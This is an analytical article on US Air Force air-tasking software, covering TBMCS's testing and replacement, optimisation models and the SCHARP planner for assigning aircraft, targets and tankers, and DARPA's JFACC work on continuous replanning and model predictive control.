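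Such software might have prevented the mix-up at H-3 airfield in 1991, when the plan and the order gave 12 bombers different targets. If the planners had changed the target in the database that produced the order, the order would have changed too. But if they had made the change only in a separate document and told nobody, the order would have kept the old target, which would still have passed every check in the table. The MAAP Toolkit reduces this risk by moving the attack plan into software. As long as staffs also keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, however, a change made there may not reach the order.

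### Why TBMCS failed its first tests

TBMCS passed its operational tests, in which military users try a system under conditions meant to resemble real work, on the third attempt. The table also includes two later versions because some of the same weaknesses returned in them.

| Test | Version | Result | Main problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | 1.0.1 | Failed | System not ready; earlier tests had too few users |
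| From January 2000 | 1.0.1 | Suspended | A fault that appeared only under a realistic daily routine |
| July 2000 | 1.0.1 | Passed, with fewer required functions | |
| May 2003 | 1.1.2 | Not effective, not suitable | Slow responses linked to the intelligence server |
| February to May 2005 | 1.1.3 | Effective; suitable, with exceptions | Nine significant problems with links to other systems, all corrected |

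Months after awarding the contract, the government told Lockheed Martin to stop work on TBMCS and to repair and field CTAPS instead. According to Collens, this put TBMCS three years behind and used up 70 per cent of its budget. The program also had no formal statement of what TBMCS must do or how staffs would use it. The Air Force assumed that the documents for the older systems would be enough, and worked on the basis that TBMCS should do at least as much as those systems did. Without an agreed standard, testers and the other services could not easily tell what would count as success.

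Both Lockheed Martin and the Air Force knew before March 1999 that the system was not ready. Air Force leaders wanted the first official test only to measure its progress, but the joint testers insisted on a pass or a fail. Collens gives three reasons why Lockheed Martin's own tests had given little warning of what would go wrong. The tests involved far fewer simultaneous users than an AOC has. They didn't run the system's processes at the same time to measure its overall performance. And because the company could not connect its plant to the outside systems, it tested each link with known inputs and outputs, which did not always show how the link would behave in service.

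Running the processes at the same time mattered because the daily orders overlap, and teams working on different days' orders read and change the same records. A test in which a few people build one order from start to finish may find every function working but not show what happens when two hundred people request data at once or one team changes a record that another is using. Collens calls the failure to test these overlapping processes a major mistake.

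The Air Force responded to the failure with more government oversight and a stricter sequence of tests. In September 1999 the users also cut the functions required of TBMCS to five essential ones. The second test, which began in January 2000, still revealed a problem that had gone unnoticed because nobody had run the system through what Collens calls a true "battle rhythm", the daily routine of an AOC at war. He does not identify the fault. The government's chief engineer for the program then took charge of the system's technical soundness, and the team wrote performance tests that imitated the routine. TBMCS passed in July.

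That pass is good evidence that the core of the system could keep up with a wartime day, but not that the original design worked, because the users had lowered the standard in between. Collens writes that pressure to field the system "basically forced relaxation of test criteria", although he also gives much of the credit to better engineering. He does not name the five functions or the ones that the users dropped, so a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better engineering and how much from the relaxed criteria.

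### Claims about size and speed

The most impressive test figures come from Lockheed Martin, which reported that TBMCS handled more than 2,500 missions and 4,597 sorties a day in a simulated ten-day air war. The requirement was 1,500 missions and 3,000 sorties. The test total was about 40 per cent more sorties than the coalition flew on its busiest day of the 1991 Gulf War, but the requirement was lower than that day's total.

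The company also claimed that TBMCS could produce orders containing three times as much information in half the time, with one-third fewer planners. These claims deserve more caution because Lockheed Martin was announcing its own product and did not say how it measured information or which staff it used for comparison. DOT&E's reports for 2003 and 2005 list defects but give no production times or order sizes that could confirm them.

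If the claims are accurate, careful reading would also be harder. Two-thirds as many planners working half as long supply one-third of the hours. If they produce three times the information, each item gets one-ninth of the working time it had before. The software may do some of the checking that people used to do, but only for faults that its rules cover.

Staff numbers show no sign of the promised saving. The AOC was about as large in 2003 as in 1991, although the coalition flew only half as many sorties a day, so the number of staff per sortie roughly doubled. The comparison is crude, because the AOC of 2003 did more work on targets that appeared at short notice and most of its staff did not write the order. Still, it suggests that any planners the software made unnecessary were soon given other work in the AOC.

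### Use in Afghanistan and Iraq

American air commanders had TBMCS in time for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In April 2001, the Air Force delivered a standard set of AOC equipment for Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. According to the GlobalSecurity overview, the equipment could produce an order that the United States could release to coalition partners, and send it to them. In Nextgov's *Air operations 'engine' running strong* (2003), Peter Garcia, the AOC's deputy systems manager, says that by the 2003 invasion of Iraq every part of the force was using TBMCS as its main system for planning and carrying out air operations.

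DOT&E reported the same year that the two versions it had already approved, 1.1 and 1.1.1, were working well in the field. This is better evidence than the contractor's press release or a manager's remark, because DOT&E was willing to fail the next version, 1.1.2, which it found neither effective nor suitable. It wanted the Air Force to fix the slow intelligence server before fielding that version.

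Collens treats the two wars as proof that the repaired program had succeeded. They show that staffs could use it to issue orders for months. But the Iraq campaign's daily average was less than half of the system's required capacity, so it tested volume less than the simulated war of 2000 did. Many crews also took off without a preplanned target, so the order contained less that could be wrong. Collens and DOT&E report whether the system ran, how fast it responded and whether it could exchange data with other systems, but not how many entries in those wartime orders contained errors.

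Exchanging data remained the most persistent difficulty. *Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS)*, DOT&E's report on the tests of 2005, attributes all nine significant problems to the links between TBMCS and other systems. It also recommends a 24-hour help desk and training for staff before they reach the theatre, because faults during an operation need quick repair. Years later, in tests of two further upgrades, DOT&E reported that most of the new software could support the tasking cycle. But it also found TBMCS incompatible with the Air Support Operations Center, the unit that sends aircraft to help ground troops, and placed this problem in its most serious category. Both findings fit the design that Collens describes, in which TBMCS had 64 connections to systems that other organisations were free to change. A change to one of those systems could break TBMCS even if TBMCS itself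 had not changed.

Testing had improved since 1999 but still faced practical limits. DOT&E reports that in March 2012 the Air Force ran the operational test of one AOC upgrade on old servers because there was too little time to install the new ones. It tested again in May on the newer, more powerful servers, with additional software fixes. The March results could not fully predict how the new servers would behave. A similar problem, on a larger scale, had caused the early tests of TBMCS to fail.

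### Attempts to replace it

By about 2013 the Air Force was modernising TBMCS to give users faster access to current information and to cut its running costs, according to *U.S. Air Force Races to Modernize Critical Battle Control System*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. TBMCS was by then part of AOC 10.1, a larger collection of software that also included the MAAP Toolkit and programs from many other suppliers. The Air Force hired Northrop Grumman to build a more tightly integrated replacement, AOC 10.2, but cancelled the project in 2017 after long delays and rising costs.

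The old software therefore had to stay in use longer. In the same year, Lockheed Martin won a contract worth about $38 million to maintain TBMCS at more than 100 locations, according to Global Military Communications' *Lockheed Martin to sustain the engine of the Air Operations Center* (2017). *Air Operations Center*, in DOT&E's report for 2018, still lists TBMCS and the MAAP Toolkit among the software written specifically for the AOC.

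Kessel Run, a software unit that the Air Force set up in 2017, tried another way. Its teams write smaller web applications, release each one once it is useful, and revise it as the staff use it. The AOC at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar began using a suite of these applications for its orders in 2021. This approach avoids the long wait for a single large delivery, and users find faults early. The applications must still work with one another and with the older systems around them, which is where TBMCS had most of its trouble.

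The Air Force was still working on the replacement in fiscal year 2025. *Theater Battle Management TBM C4I*, a program summary from the contract-data company HigherGov, lists planned software for creating, sending out and carrying out the MAAP. A companion airspace tool would evaluate requests and generate the ACO instantly. The new programs would run on a shared cloud platform and replace the MAAP Toolkit and parts of TBMCS, which implies other parts would stay.

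Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing in 2026, still describe production teams using TBMCS to write the order. The AOCs therefore probably use a mixture of systems, with Kessel Run's applications in Qatar and TBMCS, in whole or in part, elsewhere. Neither account makes clear how many centres have changed over. The plan for 2025 does not include figures on how often the new tools catch or miss faulty entries.

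## How an algorithm assigns aircraft to targets and tankers

TBMCS stored and compared the staff's choices, but people still decided which aircraft went to which target. Researchers have been writing programs to make that decision for more than 30 years. Dolan (1993) presented one in *Air Tasking Order (ATO) optimization model* for war games, whose players could not write a usable order quickly enough to keep up with the game. If there were enough aircraft, the program assigned them to every requested target. Otherwise, it chose which targets to leave out, which is the hardest of an automatic planner's choices to see in the finished order.

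### The problem in mathematical form

The basic decision is a yes or a no. Let x(p,t) equal 1 if package p attacks target t, and 0 if it does not. Each target has a value v(t), which the staff sets to reflect its priority, and each package has a probability q(p,t) of destroying it. The program looks for the set of attacks with the highest total of

v(t) × q(p,t) × x(p,t)

added up over all packages and targets. It must also respect limits such as these:

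| Limit | What the program adds up | What the total may not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Packages that attack the same target | One |
| Aircraft | Sorties that the chosen packages take from a unit in one period | Sorties the unit offers in that period |
| Weapons | Bombs of one type that the packages load at a base | The base's stock |
| Fuel | Fuel that the packages take from a tanker | Fuel the tanker can give away |
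| Timing | Aircraft refuelling from a tanker at the same moment | The number it can serve at once |

A package that cannot reach a target within the permitted hours drops out before the search begins.

*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) sets out the classic version of the problem, in which the program chooses how many weapons of each type to use against each target. A second weapon used against the same target adds less than the first. If one bomb has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a bridge, two independent bombs have a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91). The score therefore doesn't rise in proportion to the number of bombs, which makes the problem nonlinear and harder to solve. If planners also want to save weapons, there may be no single best plan, because plans that destroy more require more bombs.

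Castro (2002), in *Optimization Models for Allocation of Air Strike Assets with Persistence*, avoids the nonlinear score by listing the possible packages and calculating each one's chance of success before the search starts. The program then only picks from the list. The model also has several goals. It subtracts points from a plan for each target not attacked, for long flights, for likely losses, and for doing more or less damage than the planners asked for, and it adds points for aircraft kept in reserve. Somebody has to decide how many points a spare aircraft is worth compared with a missed target, or rank the goals strictly and have the program satisfy them in order.

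### Three targets and one tanker

Suppose that targets A, B and C have values of 10, 6 and 5, and that the aircraft attacking them need 40,000, 25,000 and 30,000 pounds of fuel. The only tanker can supply 60,000 pounds. This simplified example assumes that there are enough aircraft and that every attack succeeds.

| Targets attacked | Fuel needed (pounds) | Value | Enough fuel? |
|---|---|---|---|
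| A | 40,000 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 25,000 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 30,000 | 5 | Yes |
| B and C | 55,000 | 11 | Yes |
| A and B | 65,000 | 16 | No |
| A and C | 70,000 | 15 | No |
| A, B and C | 95,000 | 21 | No |

A planner who chooses targets in order of priority takes A first. That leaves 20,000 pounds, too little for either B or C, so the plan is worth 10. The plan with the highest total value attacks B and C and is worth 11, but it leaves out A, the most important target.

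The resulting order has consistent entries for the missions against B and C and for the tanker. It does not mention A, because an air tasking order lists only the missions to fly. A reviewer could find the omission only by comparing the order with the JIPTL, and even then could not tell whether the program had dropped A for lack of fuel or somebody had forgotten to enter it.

Whether B and C make the better plan depends on the values assigned to the targets. The JIPTL gives only their order, with A before B and B before C. Values of 12, 6 and 5 would give the same order, but A alone would then be worth more than B and C together, by 12 to 11. Someone has to turn the ranking into numbers before a program can optimise the plan, and a small change in those numbers can reverse the result. If the commander means that no combination of lesser targets may displace A, the right method is to work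 down the list rather than add up values.

The table also shows that another 5,000 pounds of fuel would allow attacks on both A and B, raising the value from 11 to 16. An experienced planner who noticed this would probably look for the extra fuel. But if a program reports only its best plan, the planner cannot tell from the output that such a small shortage reduced the value by 5.

According to Mobility Engineering's *Dynamic Air Battle Planning* (2006), a short magazine item, the software then used to create orders indicated only whether a proposed mission was valid, not whether the order was the best plan for the staff's objectives, targets and aircraft. In the example, a validity check would accept any of the first four plans in the table, although their values range from 5 to 11. The item announces two products, ATO-Link and ATO-Stream, that were supposed to find the best plan and cut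 the work to minutes, but it gives no test results for either.

The staff's division of labour adds to the difficulty. One team ranks the targets and another allocates the aircraft later, so the team that ranks A first may not know that A will use two-thirds of the fuel. In the MIT thesis *Optimized air asset scheduling within a Joint Aerospace Operations Center (JAOC)* (2015), Rossillon argues that this separation makes scheduling manageable but loses some of the overall picture. Rossillon's models choose the missions and assign the aircraft together, taking account of refuelling and packages.

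### Why the best plan becomes hard to find

Three targets allow eight possible plans, counting the one that attacks nothing, and a person can compare them all. Castro's main test had 100 targets, 20 types of package and seven bases. Each target could be attacked in 140 conceivable ways or left alone, which gives about 10²¹⁵ combinations. Most are impossible, but no computer could list them all to check which ones are.

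Solvers avoid listing them by starting with an easier problem, in which a plan may include a fraction of a mission. In the tanker example, the best fractional plan attacks A and four-fifths of B, for a value of 14.8. That plan can't be flown, but its value is a ceiling because no real plan can beat it. The solver then splits the problem into a version that must include B, with a ceiling of 14.75, and one that must exclude it, with a ceiling of about 13.3. It keeps splitting and discards any version whose ceiling is no higher than the best real plan found so far, until it has proved that 11 is the best possible value.

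This usually saves a lot of work, but it isn't guaranteed to. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper on a related allocation problem, cites a proof by Lloyd and Witsenhausen that weapon-target allocation is "at least weakly NP-complete". Roughly, this means that no known method is fast on every large case. The 2014 paper also gives a fast way to get as close to the best answer as the user likes, but only if the number of targets is fixed.

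Castro's tests show how much the difficulty of the problem depends on how missions interact. He ran two versions of his model on a desktop computer, each with 100 targets, and used two commercial solvers on each version.

| Version | Aircraft | Time to find the best plan | Time to get within 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period, one sortie per aircraft | 156 | Under 2 seconds; under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |
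| 16 periods of 15 minutes, repeat sorties allowed | 36 | 201 seconds; over 1,200 seconds | Under 1 second |

The first version was easy to solve because at most nine of its 109 constraints linked different targets; the other 100 applied to one target each. In the second version, an aircraft that flew at 08:00 might not be back in time for a target at 11:00, so an early choice affected many later ones. Finding the best plan took at least 100 times as long, even though the second version had fewer than a quarter as many aircraft and Castro allowed only one type in each package.

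Neither version had to allocate tanker fuel. Castro's model penalises packages according to how often they would need to refuel and rejects any that exceed a limit, but it assumes the fuel will be available. It also leaves out escorts and jammers. The times are therefore good evidence that a computer can match strike aircraft to targets quickly, but they don't show how long it would take to find the best complete order.

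Stopping within 5 per cent of the best plan seems a sensible compromise, and other researchers have taken similar shortcuts. *An Air Mission Planning Algorithm Using Decision Analysis and Mixed Integer Programming* (1997) describes a model that does include escorts and air defence suppression, though it omits many details of real tasking. Its fractional version quickly gave nearly optimal solutions. Rounding a few fractions probably makes little difference in a plan with hundreds of missions, but in the tanker example, rounding down leaves only A, with a value about 9 per cent below the best.

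Plans with nearly the same score can also look very different. Castro planned attacks on eight targets, then added two that were more important and ran the model again. The new plan made major changes to five of the original eight missions, dropping two targets and launching three attacks from different bases. When he added a penalty for changing the earlier plan, the model still dropped the same two targets but kept the other six missions at their original bases. This plan scored only 1 per cent worse. Without such a penalty, a staff that had checked the first plan would have had to check most of it again.

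### How SCHARP builds a strike package

SCHARP plans a whole order, including the escorts and tankers that Castro left out. The name stands for Scalable Coordinated Human-centered Automated Resilient Planning, according to USC ISI, a computing institute at the University of Southern California that worked on SCHARP's monitoring software. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded SCHARP through its Resilient Synchronized Planning and Assessment for the Contested Environment (RSPACE) program. *SCHARP Scenario Planning Algorithms*, a 2020 report by Becker, Fitzpatrick and Smith for the Kestrel Institute, a computer science research organisation, describes how it works.

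SCHARP needs a large file of data before it can start. The file gives the location of each air base, the fuel capacity and consumption of each type of aircraft, and the combinations of weapons and fuel tanks it can carry. A "unit contract" states how many sorties each squadron will fly and in which periods. The file also contains the airspace, the refuelling tracks, and requests for patrols and other missions without fixed targets. Finally, it includes a ranked target list with recommended weapons, so someone else has already done most of the weaponeering.

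Each squadron has its own small program, which offers missions to a manager program for each type of work. Becker and colleagues call these offers "bids". For the railway bridge in the earlier example, the process would run as follows:

1. The plan manager, which controls the whole process, sends the bridge to the strike manager.
2. The strike manager asks every strike squadron's program for a mission. The F-16 squadron's program looks for a period with four unused sorties, such as 06:00 to 12:00. It works out a route that keeps the aircraft in the battle area for as short a time as possible, and adds refuelling stops on the way in or out if they are necessary. It then reserves the four sorties and returns its bid. A squadron that cannot do the job returns an empty one.
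3. The strike manager compares the bids on a measure that the user has chosen, such as the shortest mission, the most damage or the fewest weapons, and plans a package around a lead mission.
4. If the route passes enemy missile sites or airfields, the strike manager requests jamming aircraft or fighter escorts, and squadrons bid for that work too. The escorts meet the F-16s at the edge of the battle area and copy their route inside it.
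5. The refuelling manager looks for a tanker with enough fuel at the right time.
6. If the lead mission cannot hit every aim point, the strike manager adds more missions along the same route.
7. If all the parts fit, the package joins the plan and its aircraft are no longer available. If an essential part is missing, SCHARP releases everything it had reserved and marks the bridge as failed. The plan manager then moves on to the next target.

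A missing tanker always makes the package fail. A missing escort does so too, unless the user has allowed strikes to fly without one.

Some of the shortcuts in this process would be hard to spot in the order. SCHARP plans escorts for the lead mission and treats them as sufficient for any strike aircraft it adds later. A package could grow from four bombers to 12 and keep the same jammers. Someone reading the order would see the jammers, but not that the program had never checked whether there were enough. For patrols, SCHARP usually accepts the first workable bid without considering the remaining squadrons, so a better-placed squadron may sit idle.

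The plan manager also handles targets one at a time in order of priority, and Becker and colleagues describe no step that removes an earlier package to make room for two later ones. In the tanker example, SCHARP would therefore plan A and mark B and C as failed. This would follow the commander's ranking but achieve one point less value than planning B and C. Grouping the targets could be worse, because SCHARP never carries out part of a task. If the three targets were a single task and still needed 95,000 pounds of fuel, it would attack none of them.

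The list of failed tasks is useful because it shows what the order leaves out. In Castro's model, a variable called NOGO similarly equals 1 for each target the plan does not attack. A staff that received such a list with the order could see at once which targets had been dropped. But neither record is part of the order, so squadrons and anyone else who receives only the order would not see it.

### Sharing out the tankers

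SCHARP models a tanker in orbit as a filling station with a limited supply of fuel. The plan manager first estimates how much fuel the day's missions will need and sends tankers to the refuelling tracks, each of which can hold up to four orbits at different altitudes. When a strike mission later needs fuel, the refuelling manager queries the tanker squadrons for the earliest available slot. It also matches the refuelling equipment, because some aircraft take fuel through a rigid boom and others through a hose and basket.

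SCHARP subtracts each booking from the tanker's remaining fuel so that it doesn't book more than the tanker can give away. A booking can also change flight times. If the only free slot is 20 minutes late, SCHARP delays the receiving mission and recalculates its later stages. The tanker may also have to land earlier, because it burns fuel from the same supply it gives away.

SCHARP can meet a request for fuel only with a tanker it has already put in orbit. The tanker squadron's program will not launch another because it has no information on which tankers from other squadrons are due on the track. SCHARP may try another track, but if its first estimate was too low, it can reject a strike for lack of fuel while a suitable tanker is still on the ground.

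### How commanders steer the plan

Users of SCHARP can set the share of the day's sorties that goes to each kind of mission, much as a joint force commander does when deciding apportionment. Becker and colleagues give an example that assigns 30 per cent to strikes on ground targets, 20 per cent to close support of troops, 20 per cent to suppressing air defences, and 15 per cent each to offensive and defensive action against enemy aircraft.

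SCHARP adds up the available sorties and multiplies the total by the percentage for each type of mission. If squadrons offer 400 sorties and the percentage for strikes is 30, then 120 should go to strikes. SCHARP fills that quota first, starting with squadrons for which the user has listed strike as the preferred role. If those squadrons don't have enough sorties, it moves on to squadrons with strike as their second choice, and so on. It then assigns the remaining sorties to close support in the same way. The result may not match the percentages, and because strikes are filled first, a shortage of aircraft tends to affect the mission types filled later.

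Users can also set the earliest and latest times for attacking each target, for instance to strike the north in the morning and the south in the evening. They can then produce several plans with different settings and compare the summary figures, so a commander can choose between, say, a defensive plan and an offensive one. But the percentages apply to whole categories, so a commander who approves 30 per cent for strikes has not necessarily approved dropping a particular target from the plan.

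Becker and colleagues say that SCHARP can compute an order with hundreds of packages and missions "in a matter of seconds". This is plausible because SCHARP does not search all the combinations, but they do not describe the computer, the scenario or the number of runs behind the claim. The speed also does not show how good the plans are, and they do not compare SCHARP's plans with the best possible ones or with plans that experienced officers made from the same data.

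### What RSPACE left to people

According to DARPA's summary of RSPACE, people supply insight and creativity while machines track details and compare options. Planners should be able to manage as many as 1,000 aircraft and other platforms, but DARPA expects that officers will not rely on computers to design their campaigns. Craig Lawrence, who managed the program, says in AFCEA's *DARPA Offers Advanced Planning System to the Air Force* that planners never end up liking a system in which they "press the easy button" and receive a plan. DARPA wanted the software to do as much as possible while planners directed it and still understood the result.

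A SCHARP user can plan one mission at a time, or request the whole order and edit it afterwards. A user who requests the whole order sets the ranking, the percentages, the times and the rule on escorts. The software then chooses the squadrons, routes, escorts and tanker slots, and its choices also determine which targets get no mission when aircraft or fuel run out. The user has to look for these failures in the finished order, whereas someone planning mission by mission would see each one as it happened.

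RSPACE also divided work between headquarters. Air Force leaders had told DARPA that a single large AOC was a weak point, because an attack or a loss of communications could stop the planning. Under RSPACE, one site might plan strikes while another planned tankers, or each might take a region. SCHARP can run on one computer or many, and a fixed document lists what each site may plan. Only one site may publish the order. Lawrence acknowledged that the Air Force would have to decide who should be responsible for each part.

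A separate program, the Distributed, Interactive, Command-and-Control Tool (DIRECT), let staff examine a plan before, during and after the flying day. BAE Systems, which built it, says that DIRECT predicts where aircraft will be, how much fuel and how many weapons they will have left, and how they might encounter enemy defences. During the day it compares these predictions with live data and alerts officers to differences. Its display could show that a flight is likely to run short of fuel far more clearly than hundreds of pages of text. However, DIRECT starts from the plan, so it has no aircraft to track for a target that was not assigned a mission.

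Air Force Magazine reports that another company, Systems and Technology Research, supplied the planner that produced the orders DIRECT displayed, and that the planner's autonomy was "on a sliding scale". It is unclear whether that planner included SCHARP. DARPA planned a week-long demonstration at an Air Force site for August or September 2019, but it offered DIRECT to Kessel Run first and hoped the planning tools would follow. BAE Systems (2021), the seller, announced that DIRECT had passed several live demonstrations with operational units and was moving into Air Force service. The announcement includes no measurements and covers only DIRECT.

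### Crews missing from the database

All these programs rely on the data they have, so a plan can pass every check even though the crew cannot fly it. Suppose a staff accepts the plan to attack B and C, but the crew assigned to B is not qualified to use its weapon and the database does not record this. The plan still passes because the aircraft is available, it can carry the weapon, and the tanker has enough fuel.

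The squadron can swap in a qualified crew if it has one. Otherwise, only the attack on C goes ahead, with a value of 5. If the program's data had shown that the crew was unqualified, it would have ruled out B and chosen A, with a value of 10. Working down the list would have avoided the problem here, but only by luck, since the unqualified crew could just as easily have been the one for A.

In a realistic case from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target needs four JASSM-ER cruise missiles, and a squadron has two F-35s that can carry two each and two pilots free to fly them. Unless the database includes the pilots' qualifications, someone has to ask the squadron whether they are qualified to use that missile. A planner who substitutes one weapon for another at the last minute has to check their qualifications again. Becker and colleagues do not list crews among SCHARP's inputs. The unit contract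 counts sorties, so they appear to assume that the squadron can find a suitable crew for each one.

Adding crews to the database would be a large job. *Air Force Crew Scheduling*, an MIT thesis, lists numerous qualifications, complex training requirements and unforeseen missions among the reasons a squadron's own schedule is hard to make. Pilots also have to stay current, so their records may be out of date within a month.

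Squadrons may never be able to record everything they know in a database. In Engineers Ireland's *US Air Force pilots get an artificial intelligence assist with scheduling aircrews*, Matthew Koch, an MIT graduate student who worked on schedules for C-17 transport crews, says that limits on daily flying hours are easy to program, but that it is harder, or even impossible, to program the knowledge that two pilots do not get on or that one pilot's strengths make up for another's weaknesses. A weapon qualification is more like a limit on flying hours, and a program can check it as easily as a call sign once squadrons share their records. Someone who knows the pilots will still have to decide which of them should fly together.

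## DARPA's JFACC program and continuous replanning

Castro's model and SCHARP each calculate a plan from the data available at the start. In the 1990s, other researchers tried to write software that would keep revising a plan while crews were flying it. Some of their methods came from the ARPA–Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, run by DARPA (then called ARPA) and an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York.

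### Objectives, tasks and dependencies

The initiative's planners represented a campaign as objectives, the tasks that achieve them, and the dependencies between them. AIAI and ISX's *Joint Air Operations Planning Process* (1997), drawn up with officers from an Air Force planning division called Checkmate, shows where these ideas came from. Staffs break a broad objective such as air superiority into smaller ones until they reach tasks that units can carry out. They rank the objectives by importance and then work out which must come first, and the two orders can differ. Destroying a weapons factory may matter most, but aircraft may have to disable the missile batteries around it first. Each objective also has a measure of merit, which states when it has been achieved, although planners often find this hard to quantify.

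To reason about a task, a program needs to know what the task requires and what it changes. *Distributed, Collaborative, Knowledge Based Air Campaign Planning* (Maybury, 1995) gives an example from SOCAP, one of the initiative's planners. Its rule for moving an army unit by air requires a force of less than 10,000 tons, a runway of more than 500 feet at each end and an air corridor between them. The move puts the unit at the second airfield, which may be what another task requires. SOCAP chained such rules together to turn a high-level objective into a plan. Whether the plan was feasible depended heavily on the rules. This one could allow a plan that was impossible to fly, because 500 feet is far too short for a loaded transport aircraft.

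SOCAP showed that this kind of planning was feasible, though it needed a fuller library of rules. Maybury reports that military users had trouble reading its plans, which were drawn as networks of linked tasks, and found bar charts of tasks against time easier to understand. Bar charts show when tasks happen but may hide why one has to wait for another, which a reviewer needs to know before rescheduling any of them.

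The tools that officers did adopt left more of the planning to people. Transport planners used one called DART to edit deployment schedules during the 1991 Gulf War. Checkmate used another, the Air Campaign Planning Tool, every day. It took planners through the method that Glosson's staff had followed in Riyadh, from objectives to targets and an attack plan, but the planners made the choices. By 1995, nobody had worked out how to link it to CTAPS, the system that produced the air tasking order.

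### A plan that could be repaired in flight

The DARPA JFACC program, named after the air commander's post, originally aimed to apply AI planning and scheduling to the AOC's work, above all the daily order. SRI International, a California research institute and one of the program's contractors, began a three-year project in April 1997. *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* (Myers, 2000) describes the resulting prototype, the Continuous Planning and Execution Framework (CPEF). Myers, who led the project, wanted "living plans" that would grow and change as reports came in.

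CPEF refined air superiority objectives down to the level of the air tasking order. It took less than a minute to produce a plan, which had several thousand elements in as many as 25 levels. However, SRI had deliberately left detailed resource requirements out of CPEF's planning rules. In the system for which SRI first wrote those rules, a separate scheduler had checked whether there were enough aircraft and weapons. CPEF's speed therefore shows that a computer can quickly work out what a campaign requires, but not that it can allocate the aircraft.

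The new part of CPEF came after planning. It searched each finished plan for assumptions that might stop being true, such as the position of enemy troops, and set up a monitor for each important one. If a report contradicted an assumption, CPEF could alert the user, repair the plan or start a standard procedure. Good planners send more missions than they need, so one failure may not matter, but CPEF could also start a repair when the number of failed missions against a group of missile sites passed a set threshold. A commander could also declare that an attack had failed even though every mission had reported success.

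CPEF repaired a plan by finding the affected objective, removing the tasks below it and planning that part again. If it found no solution, it moved up one level and replanned a larger part. The rest of the plan continued during the repair. Myers wanted repairs to change as little as possible, because redirecting people who are already carrying out a plan is disruptive. CPEF could handle only one fault at a time, so a second report that arrived during a repair had to wait.

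SRI demonstrated CPEF in December 1997, June 1998 and November 1998. In the run that Myers describes in most detail, a user set objectives, reviewed the plan and asked for changes. Once the simulated campaign had begun, CPEF responded to the loss of a pilot with a rescue mission. After a later report of new enemy missiles, the commander decided to attack the command posts supporting them, and CPEF revised the plan. It revised the plan again after several missions failed.

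These exercises demonstrated functions but did not test whether continuous repair leads to a better campaign. SRI had to build its own simulator, which Myers calls "zero-fidelity". It did not track the simulated world. Users set each action's chance of success and duration, and the simulator reported the outcomes. SRI meant to use it to compare repair strategies, but DARPA ended the original program in December 1998 before anyone ran the experiments.

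The June demonstration also showed how hard it was to share a plan. CPEF's plans for it had about 2,200 elements, and each plan took nearly 15 minutes to store on the program's central server, so the team had to load them in advance. The server stored many of the details as plain text that only people could interpret, so another contractor's tool for criticising plans could not have used those details.

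### Why DARPA turned to control theory

*Bringing Control Theory to C2*, a 2000 progress report by the program's manager, Colonel Daniel McCorry, and its chief technologist, Stephen Morse, explains why the program changed direction. McCorry and Morse write that other military programs were doing similar work and that DARPA's job was to fund something revolutionary; they do not claim that AI planning had failed. For these reasons, they closed the old effort and invited specialists in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system on course, to try the problem.

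Myers's account of the first effort is less tidy. DARPA diverted SRI's small team from research to building demonstrations almost from the start. The main demonstration focused on producing a single plan, and its organisers decided to include changes during execution only a few weeks beforehand. Myers had a stake in the cancelled work, and McCorry and Morse had one in its replacement, but their accounts are compatible. Neither contains test results that would show whether continuous AI planning worked.

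A control system repeatedly observes the current state, compares it with the goal, calculates new actions and sends them out. A thermostat does this with one temperature and one heater. Suppose an air campaign has to disable 12 enemy radars in three days. The controller's model predicts that each strike package will disable one radar, so it sends four on the first day. Reports then show ten radars still working, not the expected eight. If the controller is set to treat the shortfall as chance, it keeps its estimate and sends five packages on each of the next two days. If it lowers its estimate to an average of half a radar per package, it needs ten packages a day. With only six available, it cannot reach the goal, and somebody has to change the goal or find more aircraft.

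The controller's decisions depend on the reports it receives. If four radars are out of action but only two have been reported, it will send aircraft to bomb the other two unnecessarily. McCorry and Morse compare their idea to the F-16's flight control computer, which keeps an unstable aircraft steady so that the pilot can concentrate on fighting. However, the F-16's computer gets frequent measurements from its own sensors and moves the control surfaces itself, while an air campaign's controller has to wait for people to carry out its instructions and report back. Myers notes that these reports may be late or missing, and that the software may not even receive word of whether a mission took place.

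Feedback can also create new faults. McCorry and Morse list several that their program's system architect was looking for. A controller may overcorrect, sending too many aircraft and then too few. Two parts of the system may also act on information that has just changed. For example, two planning programs may each find 30,000 pounds of spare fuel on the same tanker and book 24,000 of it. Both bookings look valid when made, but the tanker cannot supply both.

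### Model predictive control

In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to predict the results of possible actions over a limited period, called the horizon. It chooses the best sequence of actions but carries out only the first. Then it observes what happened, moves the horizon forward and calculates again. With a three-day horizon, it plans Monday to Wednesday and carries out Monday's part. On Tuesday it makes a new plan that runs to Thursday.

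McCorry and Morse describe a version that also accounts for its own future replanning, so that it can delay a decision until better information arrives. Suppose one strike package is free and a supply depot is worth 6 points if attacked this morning. By the afternoon the enemy will have moved some of the supplies, so the depot will be worth 4. There is a 50 per cent chance that a missile launcher worth 10 will come out of hiding, and a noon report will show whether it has. For simplicity, every attack on a target that is there succeeds.

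| Decision in the morning | Launcher appears | Launcher stays hidden | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the depot now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Commit the package to the depot this afternoon | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Commit the package to the launcher this afternoon | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait for the noon report, then choose | 10 | 4 | 7 |

A planner who has to fix the whole day's targets in the morning will attack the depot, but a controller that is due to replan at noon will hold the package until then, for an average gain of one point. If the estimated chance that the launcher will appear is below one in three, attacking the depot at once is better. An officer who saw only the morning's plan would see an idle package and could not tell whether the controller was holding it for the noon replan or had missed a target.

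The method can also discourage unnecessary changes. Suppose the current plan is worth 100 points and a new one is worth 103 but alters eight missions. If the controller deducts half a point for each altered mission, the new plan's score falls to 99 and the controller keeps the old one. Castro's penalty for changing an earlier plan worked the same way. Setting the penalty is a military decision as well as a technical one, because squadrons get constant changes if it is too low and fly missions that no longer make sense if it is too high.

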